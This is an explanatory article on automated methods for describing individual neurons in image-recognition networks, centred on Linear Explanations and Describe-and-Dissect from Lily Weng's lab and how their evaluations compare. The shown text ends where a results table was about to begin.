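# Linear Explanations and Describe-and-Dissect: two methods from Lily Weng's lab for describing individual neurons

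## What it means to describe a neuron, and why one label can fail

Linear Explanations and Describe-and-Dissect are methods that describe in words what a single neuron in an image-recognition network responds to. Both come from the lab of Tsui-Wei (Lily) Weng, an assistant professor in the Halıcıoğlu Data Science Institute at UC San Diego. They appeared in 2024 as successors to CLIP-Dissect, which the lab presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023.

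A neural network for images performs its calculations in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and each of its units, or neurons, combines them into a new output using weights set during training. In a convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so its output is a coarse map of values. Research on describing neurons treats each such unit, called a channel, as one neuron and usually averages its map into a single number, the neuron's activation for that image. ResNet-50, a standard network used throughout this work, has 2,048 such neurons in the last layer before its output.

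In a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, each output neuron stands for one class, such as "sea lion". The hidden neurons between the input and the output have no preassigned meaning. Training adjusts their weights to improve the network's answers, and researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to.

To do that they run a large set of images, the probing dataset, through the network and record the neuron's activation on each. For images x₁ to x_N, neuron k yields a list

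q_k = [g(A_k(x₁)), …, g(A_k(x_N))]

where A_k(x) is the neuron's map on image x and g is the averaging step. With the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, that is 50,000 numbers per neuron. A description replaces the list with a few words from which a reader could tell which images got high numbers and, ideally, which got low ones. Most methods make the job easier by sorting the list and looking only at the top of it, the top-activating images.

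### Why anyone wants the words

One use of neuron descriptions is auditing a network, because people can search the descriptions instead of inspecting every neuron. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) examined networks trained on a version of ImageNet with all faces blurred for privacy. They generated descriptions of the neurons, picked out those that mentioned faces or facial features such as eyes and noses, and checked those neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, compared with 213 in networks of the same designs trained on ordinary photographs. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces.

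The same researchers used descriptions to repair a network. They trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the name of the class written in a corner, then tested it on photographs with random class names in the corner. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text. Deleting 13 neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, words or letters raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points if the researchers did not use those images to decide when to stop deleting.

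People can also describe neurons well by eye, but the work is slow. In the essay *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and still thought they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

Weng has described the purpose in similar terms. In UC San Diego's *How Trustworthy is AI?* (2025), a magazine interview, she said that people want an AI system to tell them "what it does and how it makes a decision", so that they can monitor or audit it for bias. She said that AI's opacity is an issue her lab has focused on, and that lack of trust is a major bottleneck in health care. In *Towards Trustworthy Deep Learning* (Weng, 2024), the abstract of a talk at the AAAI conference, she complained that manual inspection and hand annotation slow the research down, and set the goal of a "fully-automated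 and flexible" method that needs minimal human effort. In *Toward Trustworthy AI* (Weng, 2025), the abstract of a July 2025 talk at Stanford, she listed CLIP-Dissect and both successors as automated ways of "unveiling the inner workings of neural networks". These aims are broad, and how far a given description would support an audit depends on how the method produced it.

### From labelled pixels to CLIP

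The earliest automatic method compared outlines. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, merged several existing image collections into one, which they named Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark exact pixels. For each neuron k they found the threshold that its map exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset, enlarged each map to the size of its image, and kept the region above the threshold, M_k(x). They then compared those regions with the labelled regions L_c(x) of every concept c, 1,197 of them, using intersection over union:

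IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

A neuron would score 1 for "dog" if its regions coincided exactly with the labelled dogs, and 0 if they never overlapped with one. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they found that changing it affected how many detectors each network had, not how the networks ranked. When a neuron passed the threshold for several concepts, they kept only the highest-scoring one.

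Their score also gave some reason to study single neurons, because the original neurons matched human concepts far more often than arbitrary mixtures of them did. Rotating a layer's activations makes every new unit a mixture of all the old ones without losing any information. When Bau and colleagues did this to a layer of 256 neurons, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

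Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether the automatic labels fitted the neurons that people could interpret in AlexNet, an older network. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first, where they accepted 82% of the labels that people had written. Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers pick up. The method can name only concepts that are in Broden, and adding one means paying people to outline it in many pictures.

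Hernandez and colleagues got rid of the list. Their method, MILAN, writes a free phrase, and for that it needs examples of people doing the same. They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, showed the top-activating image regions of each to three people, and asked what the regions had in common. On the resulting 60,000 answers they trained two models. One is a captioner that estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would give description d for a set of regions E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that description for any neuron at all. Given the 15 top-activating images of a new neuron, MILAN picks the phrase with the highest value of

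log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The subtraction penalises phrases that would suit almost anything. A description in this format can express relations that no single word covers. For example, one neuron in a scene-recognition network responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to grass alone.

The drawback is that MILAN depends on those 60,000 answers. It described regions that include brass instruments as "noodle dishes", and a neuron that people described as "sea life" as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues themselves warned that the descriptions are partial and potentially noisy. *CoSy* (2024), an evaluation of neuron-describing methods, states that needing this hand-collected dataset limits MILAN on tasks the dataset doesn't cover.

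CLIP-Dissect needs no labels of any kind. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, built it on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and phrases into vectors. CLIP's training pulled the vector of each picture towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the inner product of a picture's vector and a phrase's vector measures how well they fit. The user supplies two things, which need have nothing to do with each other: a probing dataset, and a concept set, meaning a list of candidate words or phrases fixed in advance. By default the list is the 20,000 most common English words. The procedure has three steps:

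1. CLIP scores every image i against every concept j, P_ij = I_i · T_j, where I_i and T_j are the two vectors. Each concept now has its own list of scores, one per image.
2. The target network runs on the same images, which gives the neuron's list of activations q_k.
3. The concept whose list best matches q_k becomes the neuron's label.

CLIP-Dissect's accuracy depends heavily on how the last step measures the best match. In a test on output neurons, where the right answer is the class name, cosine similarity between the two full lists found the exact name for about 10% of neurons on average. SoftWPMI, the measure Oikarinen and Weng chose, found it for 77%, and for 95% when the probing images came from ImageNet. SoftWPMI gives each image a probability of being a true example of what the neuron detects, from 0.998 for the top-activating image down to 0.97 for the hundredth, and zero for the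 rest. In practice, then, CLIP-Dissect uses only the top hundred images, though it records activations on the entire probing dataset. SoftWPMI scores concepts higher if CLIP finds them in those hundred images and, like MILAN, lower if they would suit other neurons just as well.

CLIP-Dissect was still a large practical advance. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than four hours. Users can change its vocabulary by editing a text file. It could also name things that its probing images did not contain. When those images included no birds, it gave the correct species to 22 of 59 output neurons for birds.

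The method averages each activation map, so it has no information about where in the picture the neuron responded. It tends to name an object that appears alongside the feature, such as "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes or "underwater" for one closer to blue. It failed to identify a neuron for white backgrounds. It also works only on images that CLIP handles well, which may rule out specialised material such as astronomical images. Two evaluators looked at 500 randomly chosen neurons with their ten top-activating images and judged the labels a good match for about 65% of them. Some of the others may have been neurons that no short phrase would describe.

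### Where a single label goes wrong

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic. The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image network in which Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To check whether a shared shape explained all three, they generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. They suspected that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network spreads features across many neurons and can therefore represent more features than it has neurons.

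Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, too many to consider one at a time. A method that returns only one concept also can't fully describe a polysemantic neuron. Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring concept, and CLIP-Dissect does the same by design. MILAN could in principle name several concepts, but for a neuron in its own tests that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

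Even when a neuron has only one meaning, a word from a fixed list may not describe it fully. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that this problem is worst in the middle layers, where neurons respond to things that are neither a plain colour nor a nameable object. A longer list helps only up to a point, because someone has to think of the right phrase before the method can choose it.

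The other weakness is that the label rests on only the few images that activate the neuron most. MILAN uses 15 images and CLIP-Dissect 100, which are 0.03% and 0.2% of a 50,000-image dataset. When Oikarinen and Weng presented CLIP-Dissect, they also sampled images from further down the ranking. The labels fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% often showed something only loosely related. Colour labels still fitted better than object labels. Some of this is inevitable, because a probing dataset has a limited number of pictures of any given thing, and other pictures must rank below them. But it can also mean that the neuron has another role. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) describe a ResNet-50 neuron that responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based only on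 the top images would leave out the animals.

Each of the two successors addresses some of these problems but leaves much of the rest. Nicholas Bai, Rahul Iyer, Tuomas Oikarinen, Akshay Kulkarni and Weng released Describe-and-Dissect as a preprint in March 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. It uses existing captioning, language and image-generation models to compose a phrase instead of choosing one from a fixed list, but it still starts from the top-activating images. Oikarinen and Weng presented Linear Explanations at the ICML conference in Vienna in 2024. It fits a weighted sum of several concepts to the neuron's full range of activations, but it still takes those concepts from a list fixed in advance.

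## Writing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts

The case for Linear Explanations (LE) starts with a measurement of how much the top-activating images matter. Oikarinen and Weng took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, set one neuron's activation to zero on all 50,000 validation images, and compared the network's output on each image with its normal output. They did this for every neuron in turn. They define the impact of neuron k on image x as

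I_k(x) = ½ [ΔAcc_k(x) − ΔL_k(x)]

Here ΔAcc_k(x) is the accuracy on the image with the neuron minus the accuracy without it. ΔL_k(x) is the same difference in loss, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. Dividing each by the network's total over all images puts them on comparable scales. Impact is positive where the neuron helps and negative where it hurts.

Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact, ignoring signs, that falls on the fraction β of images with the highest activations:

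TI_k(β) = Σ_{top β of images} |I_k(x)| / Σ_{all images} |I_k(x)|

If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal β. On average across ResNet-50's neurons, the 15 images that MILAN uses account for 0.258% of the impact, and the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses account for 1.522%. The top tenth of images account for 31.42% and the top half for 77.46%, so more than a fifth comes from the lower half.

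Each of the top 15 images still has about eight times the impact of an average image. The ratio is closer to eleven in layer 4, the last block before the output, and below two in the first layer.

The measure also depends on replacing activations with zero. Suppose a neuron outputs about 0.5 on most images. Zeroing it disturbs the later layers on all of those images, even though an output of 0.5 doesn't distinguish them. Replacing the activation with its average would barely affect the later layers on those images and would probably concentrate the impact on images with unusually high or low activations. The few top images account for such small shares of a neuron's effect that they would probably still leave out most of it, but the exact percentages would probably change.

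### How LE finds the formula

LE describes a neuron with a formula such as "2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47", which anyone can use to predict the neuron's activation on a new picture. To find the formula, LE first randomly splits the probing dataset into 70% for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for testing.

It then needs a table P of how likely each concept is to be present in each image. Oikarinen and Weng fill the table in two ways. LE(Label) uses human labels, so every entry is 0 or 1. For ImageNet, these labels are the class names plus broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so a picture labelled as a lobster also counts as a crustacean.

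LE(SigLIP) estimates the entries with SigLIP, a more recent model similar to CLIP. This allows a much larger concept set of 8,438 entries, drawn from the ImageNet class names, the Broden labels and a list of 6,800 English nouns. For concept i and image j, with SigLIP's vectors T_i and I_j, the entry is

P_ij = σ(a · T_i · I_j + a · b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Oikarinen and Weng chose the constants a and b that made SigLIP's estimates agree best with human labels for the ImageNet classes and their broader categories.

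The sigmoid matters because a picture usually contains several concepts, and a sigmoid scores each one separately. CLIP's training uses a softmax, which makes the probabilities of all the candidates add up to 1. In a photograph of a dog on a sofa, "dog", "animal" and "sofa" should each get a probability near 1, but under a softmax the three together couldn't exceed 1.

Next comes a regression. With q as the neuron's list of activations on the fitting images, LE looks for one weight per concept, collected in w, that minimises

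‖wᵀP − q‖² + λ [0.99 ‖w‖₁ + 0.005 ‖w‖²]

The first term is the squared prediction error over all the fitting images, so low activations count as well as high ones. The second is a penalty, mostly on the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Oikarinen and Weng found this step unstable when they tried to get down to about five concepts with it alone. They therefore use its weights only to decide which concepts to try in a second step, a greedy search:

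1. Take the ten concepts with the largest weights, leaving out any that the search has already chosen or rejected.
2. For each of the ten, fit a small linear model on that concept plus those already chosen, and measure the correlation between its predictions and the neuron's activations on the validation images.
3. Reject every concept that fails to raise the correlation by 0.02, and add the one that raises it most.
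4. Repeat until the formula has ten concepts or all the candidates fail.

A final fit on the chosen concepts, without a penalty, sets the weights in the formula. In layer 4 of ResNet-50, the formulas average 4.4 concepts for LE(Label) and 4.7 for LE(SigLIP). Explaining each neuron takes about four seconds on one graphics processor, after a single half-hour run of SigLIP over the images.

The greedy search does not make the formulas more accurate overall. When Oikarinen and Weng skipped it and used the five concepts with the largest weights, LE(SigLIP) did equally well and LE(Label) did slightly better. They kept the search because it gives a neuron with one meaning a short formula and a complicated neuron a longer one.

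### Two neurons as examples

The crustacean formula above is the LE(Label) description of a neuron in layer 4. Its predictions for three photographs are easy to work out by hand:

- For a lobster, 2.45 × 1 + 1.30 × 0 + 0.47 = 2.92.
- For a trumpet, 2.45 × 0 + 1.30 × 1 + 0.47 = 1.77.
- For a dog, 2.45 × 0 + 1.30 × 0 + 0.47 = 0.47.

LE(SigLIP) describes this neuron as 4.02 × seafood + 3.81 × crustacean + 3.47 × wind instrument + 0.44. The formula names two kinds of object and gives their relative strength, which no single label could do. CLIP-Dissect labeled the neuron "lobster", and MILAN labeled it "human hands". MILAN's label is odd but may contain a clue, since people hold both lobsters and trumpets. However, the LE(SigLIP) formula doesn't include "hand", even though it is one of the Broden labels.

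The example also shows a weakness of LE(Label). An ImageNet picture has one class label, so it counts as a crustacean, a wind instrument or neither, and the formula can only predict 2.92, 1.77 or 0.47, but the neuron's five strongest activations are all above 5.9. LE(SigLIP) can do better because its entries are graded. If a picture's SigLIP scores are 0.9 for "crustacean" and 0.5 for "seafood", the prediction is 5.88, and a picture of a less obvious lobster gets a lower prediction.

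Neuron 136, which responds to both snow scenes and dog-like animals, shows why it helps to fit the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to the neuron's highest activation into eight equal intervals and plotted the classes of the images in each. Snowmobiles, skis and sleds dominate the upper intervals, and LE(Label) gives them weights of 2.78, 2.60 and 1.97. Dogs and similar animals fill the lower intervals. Oikarinen and Weng treat these as two distinct roles, but they may be related, because ImageNet has a class for dog sleds and huskies often appear in snow. Neuron 140, by contrast, responds to birds across almost its whole range, with different kinds of bird at different levels.

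### Testing a formula by simulation

A few good examples say little about thousands of neurons, so Oikarinen and Weng also needed a test that they could run automatically. They adapted simulation, which OpenAI researchers had introduced in 2023 for language models. A simulator gets the description and an image that played no part in producing it, and predicts the neuron's activation from those alone. Here the simulator is a second, larger SigLIP model, which estimates how likely each concept in the description is to be present. Its prediction is

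s(x) = Σ w_i · P_sim(c_i | x)

where c_i are the concepts and w_i their weights. A method that gives a single label counts as a formula with one concept of weight 1. For ImageNet, the test covers 10,000 images.

The correlation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if there is no linear relation. It ignores scale and offset, so single labels don't score lower for lacking fitted weights or a constant.

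The ablation score tests the description inside the network. Oikarinen and Weng replace the neuron's activation with the simulated value, suitably rescaled, and measure how far the network's loss moves on each image:

α = 1 − Σ |L_sim(x) − L(x)| / Σ |L_mean(x) − L(x)|

L is the normal loss, L_sim the loss with simulated activations, and L_mean the loss when the neuron always outputs its average. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. These are the results for layer 4 of ResNet-50, including a second run of the correlation test with a CLIP model as the simulator:

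| Method | Correlation, SigLIP simulator | Correlation, CLIP simulator | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.173 | 0.022 |
| LE(Label) | 0.292 | 0.255 | 0.043 |
| LE(SigLIP) | 0.377 | 0.296 | 0.073 |

LE(SigLIP) has twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect and more than three times its ablation score. It also scores higher than CLIP-Dissect on two other convolutional networks, with 0.437 against 0.221 on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places and 0.497 against 0.230 on a VGG-16 trained on small images.

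The scores are low in absolute terms, so the formulas tell a reader something about a neuron but can't replace it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a linear prediction accounts for, so 0.377 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activations, and CLIP-Dissect's 0.187 to about 3.5%. The ablation score is even lower, since replacing the neuron with the LE(SigLIP) formula avoids only about 7% of the disturbance caused by fixing the neuron at its average.

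The comparison's design also favours LE. LE can use up to ten concepts, fitted to the full range of activations, which is what the test measures. CLIP-Dissect gives one label, chosen to suit the top hundred images. Testing on unseen images shows that LE hasn't just memorised its data, but it doesn't remove this advantage. *DUNE* (2026), by Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, uses a version of the score that allows only one concept per neuron. The paper applies it to DINOv2, another image network, to compare the original neurons with the more specific subunits that its method splits them into. The neurons averaged about 10%, and the subunits 34%.

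The use of correlation as the measure has better support. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They took neurons with a known or best-fitting concept and damaged the concept's labels, either by deleting half of them at random or by adding as many false ones. A sound measure should give the damaged version a lower score, and correlation did so for more than 99% of neurons in both tests. Recall never fell when false labels were added, so a description as broad as "animal" can get a perfect recall score for a neuron that responds only to dogs. Recall is in effect what researchers measure when they ask people whether a label fits the top-activating images. Correlation was also the best measure for identifying the right concept for neurons whose function was known in advance.

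### Whether SigLIP is marking its own work

LE(SigLIP) uses one SigLIP model to write the formula and another to test it. If both models make the same error about a word, a formula that would mislead a person can still score well. Oikarinen and Weng note this risk and say the two models should differ, but two SigLIP models may still share many mistakes.

As a check, they repeated the test with the CLIP simulator. Every method scored lower, which they attributed mainly to CLIP being a weaker simulator. LE(SigLIP) fell the most, from 0.377 to 0.296, so part of its original score did come from the similarity between its model and the simulator. It still scored highest, even though the new simulator was related to the model used in CLIP-Dissect. LE(Label), which doesn't use SigLIP to write its formulas, came second with both simulators. The similarity therefore inflates LE(SigLIP)'s lead over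 LE(Label) but can't explain why both beat the older methods. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) later used human raters instead of a simulator, and LE again performed best overall.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

LE uses whether a concept appears anywhere in an image and ignores its position. This matters little in layer 4, because the network averages each map before producing its output. Position matters more in earlier layers, and the correlation scores of LE(SigLIP) drop to 0.265 in layer 3, 0.218 in layer 2 and 0.231 in layer 1. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that neurons in these layers are also harder to describe in words. They suggest labeling regions or single pixels instead of whole images, which would make the table P far larger and the method slower.

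A longer concept set does not always help. LE(SigLIP) scored 0.356 with CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 common English words, less than with its own 8,438 concepts. Oikarinen and Weng think the longer list is noisier and lacks some of the precise class names. With only the 1,000 class names, LE(SigLIP) scored 0.338.

A weighted sum also can't express a condition, such as a neuron responding to grass only when animals are nearby. If LE gives "grass" and "animal" positive weights, it predicts some extra activation for an empty lawn. It can avoid this if the concept list includes a phrase for the combination. Compositional Explanations, a 2020 extension of Network Dissection, handles conditions by joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Oikarinen and Weng prefer sums because logical formulas take longer to find and lose information by treating a neuron as either on or off.

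The method can also miss concepts that suppress a neuron. A formula could include a negative weight, but the greedy search tries concepts with the largest positive weights first and stops when all ten candidates fail, so it may never try a concept with a strongly negative weight.

Such concepts seem to be common. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. This can happen when a neuron has a negative connection to an earlier neuron that detects the concept, and some other input keeps it active when the concept is absent. To look for this effect, they pasted a small patch into a corner of each of the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer of ResNet-50. The average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch, and 0.03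 with a patch chosen from those that activated the neuron least. Patches showing the concepts that Compositional Explanations marks with NOT had no more effect than random patches, so including NOT in its explanations did not help that method find the suppressing concepts.

In Hesse and colleagues' examples, the suppressing concept often belonged to a similar class. One neuron that responds to features of border collies is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. They point out that LE would have trouble detecting this, because it records activations after the network has turned all negative values into zeros. A picture that strongly suppresses the neuron is then recorded as zero, just like one that merely fails to activate it. The difference would show up only in pictures that contain both the activating and the suppressing concept, and few photographs in ImageNet show a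 border collie beside a Leonberger. To find suppressing concepts, LE would probably have to record the values before the negative ones are set to zero, and choose which concepts to try by the absolute value of their weights.

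## Generating a description in words, and testing it

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) doesn't need the preset list of concepts that Linear Explanations has to choose from and combine. It captions the images that activate a neuron most, has a language model summarise the captions into candidate descriptions, and generates new images to choose between the descriptions. Bai and colleagues call the method training-free because, unlike MILAN, it needs no model trained to describe neurons.

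### From images to candidate phrases

The first step adds crops to the probing dataset. A captioner describes whatever is prominent in a picture, including things that have no effect on the neuron, so DnD cuts out the parts of the top-activating images where the neuron is active. To decide which parts count as active, it uses Otsu's method, a standard way of separating foreground from background. This picks the threshold on the neuron's map that maximises

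σ² = W_b W_f (μ_b − μ_f)²

where W_b and W_f are the shares of positions below and above the threshold, and μ_b and μ_f are the average values there. DnD draws a box around each region above the threshold and crops the largest ones. The crops then go through the network and compete with whole images for a place among the top-activating images. Whole images stay in because a crop can lose the context. For one neuron in the first layer of ResNet-50, the crops showed only the colour blue, while the whole images showed water.

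In the second step, a model called BLIP captions each top-activating image. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo shortens the captions and then writes a label of one to five words that covers most of them. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, captions about a red tractor, a red dress and a red Camaro lead to the label "red-themed scenes". DnD collects five such labels as candidates. When Bai and colleagues skipped the summarising and used raw captions as candidates, a neuron for the colour orange was labelled "pile of oranges", which fitted only one of its images.

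### Choosing between the candidates

A candidate may name something that merely happens to appear in the top-activating images. The third step therefore tests it on new ones. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes ten images for each candidate. The network runs on all 50, and DnD ranks them by the neuron's activation, with rank 1 for the highest. For candidate j it takes the five best ranks, H_j1 to H_j5, and averages their squares:

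m_j = (H_j1² + … + H_j5²) / 5

It then sorts the N candidates by m_j, lowest first, and calculates

score_j = (N − r_j) · s_j

where r_j is the candidate's place in that order and s_j is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between its generated images and the neuron's original top-activating images. The candidate with the highest score becomes the description.

Here is an invented case with three candidates, and so 30 generated images:

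| Candidate | Best five ranks | Mean squared rank | N − r | Image similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped animals | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 | 20.6 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| black-and-white patterns | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 56.4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| grassland | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 171 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

"Striped animals" wins even though its images look least like the originals. "Black-and-white patterns" would need a similarity more than twice that of "striped animals" to overtake it. With the usual five candidates, the factors are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the runner-up on activation can win if its similarity is more than a third higher than the leader's. The factor depends only on the order of the mean squared ranks, so "striped animals" would get the same factor if it had barely beaten the next candidate.

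These details seem to matter little. When volunteers rated labels from different scoring rules, those from a plain average of all ten ranks got 3.95 out of 5 and those from the formula above got 3.93.

### Replacing the component models

The three models work separately, so a user can replace any of them. Switching from BLIP to BLIP-2 produced mostly similar labels, although BLIP-2 missed some simple features in early layers.

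The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues tested the models on 26 output neurons and measured how close each label was in meaning to the class name. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.45 and Llama 2 scored 0.47, compared with 0.14 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.46 on all 1,000 output neurons, so its low score on the 26 may be due more to the sample than to the model. MILAN scored 0.28 on the full set.

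Another test replaced BLIP's captions with single words from CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000. The score on output neurons fell only from 0.459 to 0.447, so using captions instead of single words made almost no difference there. Bai and colleagues think captions matter more in the middle layers, which were the original reason for generating descriptions, but they support this with examples rather than a score.

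### The original human study

To compare DnD with earlier methods, Bai and colleagues hired online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a neuron's ten top-activating images and four descriptions, one per method. The worker rated how well each description fitted most of the images, from 1 to 5, then chose the best description. The study covered 800 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 in a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places, with three workers per neuron.

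| Method | Rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen best, ResNet-50 | Rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen best, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% | 3.33 | 12.62% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% | 3.14 | 13.32% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% | 3.52 | 19.39% |
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.89% | 4.14 | 54.67% |

DnD's lead is large, but the comparison favored DnD because its own procedure chose the ten images. MILAN had described a partly different set, because it ranks images by the highest value in the neuron's map instead of the average. Bai and colleagues also discarded about a quarter of the responses, in which the worker chose as best a description they had not given their highest rating. They write that such results "should be taken with a grain of salt", since there is no neutral way to choose the images.

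A smaller study measured the effect of the third step. Taking the first candidate without generating images gave an average rating of 3.84, and the full procedure gave 3.97. Ratings improved in layers 2 to 4 but not in layer 1. Bai and colleagues say users can skip the step to save computing time.

Some of the failures come from turning images into text so early. If no caption mentions a visual feature, the language model can't put it in the label. One neuron seems to respond to animal ears, but DnD described resting animals. Another seems to respond to lines, which DnD missed because they were part of natural scenes. When the images have no clear common theme, DnD tends to give a generic label such as "patterned items".

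DnD is also slow, taking 38.8 seconds per neuron compared with about four for LE. In a later comparison on one type of graphics processor, DnD took about 55 hours to describe all 2,048 neurons in layer 4 of ResNet-50, while LE took about one hour.

### Using the descriptions on land-cover networks

Bai and colleagues also tried DnD on two networks that classify land from aerial or satellite images. In one, they deleted neurons whose descriptions resembled no other neuron's. Removing 59% of a layer this way left accuracy at 72.0%, compared with 71.6% for the intact network and 70.0% after random deletions. However, they retrained the final classifier after each deletion, which can hide the damage. When they kept the classifier fixed and removed 51% of the same layer, accuracy fell to 56.0%, compared with 49.5% after random deletions.

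In the other network, DnD associated 42% of a layer's neurons with fishing, and deleting them did not change the accuracy for any class. Deleting the 30% that DnD associated with pink or purple cut accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations with these colours. That may be right, but colour can also be a legitimate clue to land cover. They also did not report the effect of deleting a random 30% of the neurons.

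### Why a good rating can mislead

The human study tested whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* why this test is not enough. Suppose a probing dataset has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat. The right description is "pet". Recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images showing the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is calculated here from whole images, whereas Network Dissection calculates it from image regions.

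| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that activates on pets, a rater who sees only the activating images is measuring recall, and "animal" fits those images as well as "pet" does. The rater never sees the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which would show that "animal" is too broad. Precision has the opposite weakness, because "dog" and "cat" also get full marks even though they are too narrow.

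The paper's two sanity checks make a concept too narrow or too broad in the same way, by deleting half of its labels or adding as many false ones. A measure passes if its score drops noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in every version of both checks. Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

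Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron responds to 100 images out of 10,000, and a description covers those 100 plus 100 wrong ones. Its accuracy is still 99%, because it is right about the 9,800 images that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, but its IoU is only 0.5. Even correlation fails if researchers calculate it on a sample that is half top-activating images and half random ones, a common shortcut in work on language models.

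Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that tests on generated images favour descriptions that are too specific. Images generated from the word "dog" would all activate the pet neuron, so the test would not show that cats activate it too. DnD's third step has this bias. Its second step favours descriptions that are too broad, because the captions come only from activating images and a broad label can cover them all. The two biases may partly offset each other, but neither step uses images from lower in the neuron's activation range.

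### A retest across all activation levels

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues used human raters to measure correlation instead. Each rater sees a description and 15 images and selects the images that contain the described concept. The researchers then compare the answers with the neuron's activations. Having three people rate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 per description, so the researchers looked for ways to use fewer answers.

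The test mainly used images on which both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate of the concept were far from average. Each image counted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which kept the result unbiased. Choosing images this way cut the number needed by a factor of about 30.

They also had to deal with mistakes, since raters were wrong about 13% of the time on images with known labels. They used Bayes' rule to combine two raters' answers with a prior probability π that the concept is present. If both raters say yes, the result is

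P = 0.87² π / [0.87² π + 0.13² (1 − π)]

In one version π is always 1%, so the scores depend on the raters alone. Two yes answers then give a probability of 31%. In the other version π is SigLIP's estimate for the image. If that estimate is 50%, the same two answers give 98%, so SigLIP can strongly influence the result.

The study compared five methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a network of a different design, for a total of $720. It limited LE(SigLIP) to one concept per neuron. Two of the methods came from other groups: INVERT, which picks labels from a fixed set, and MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on the neuron. These are the average correlations:

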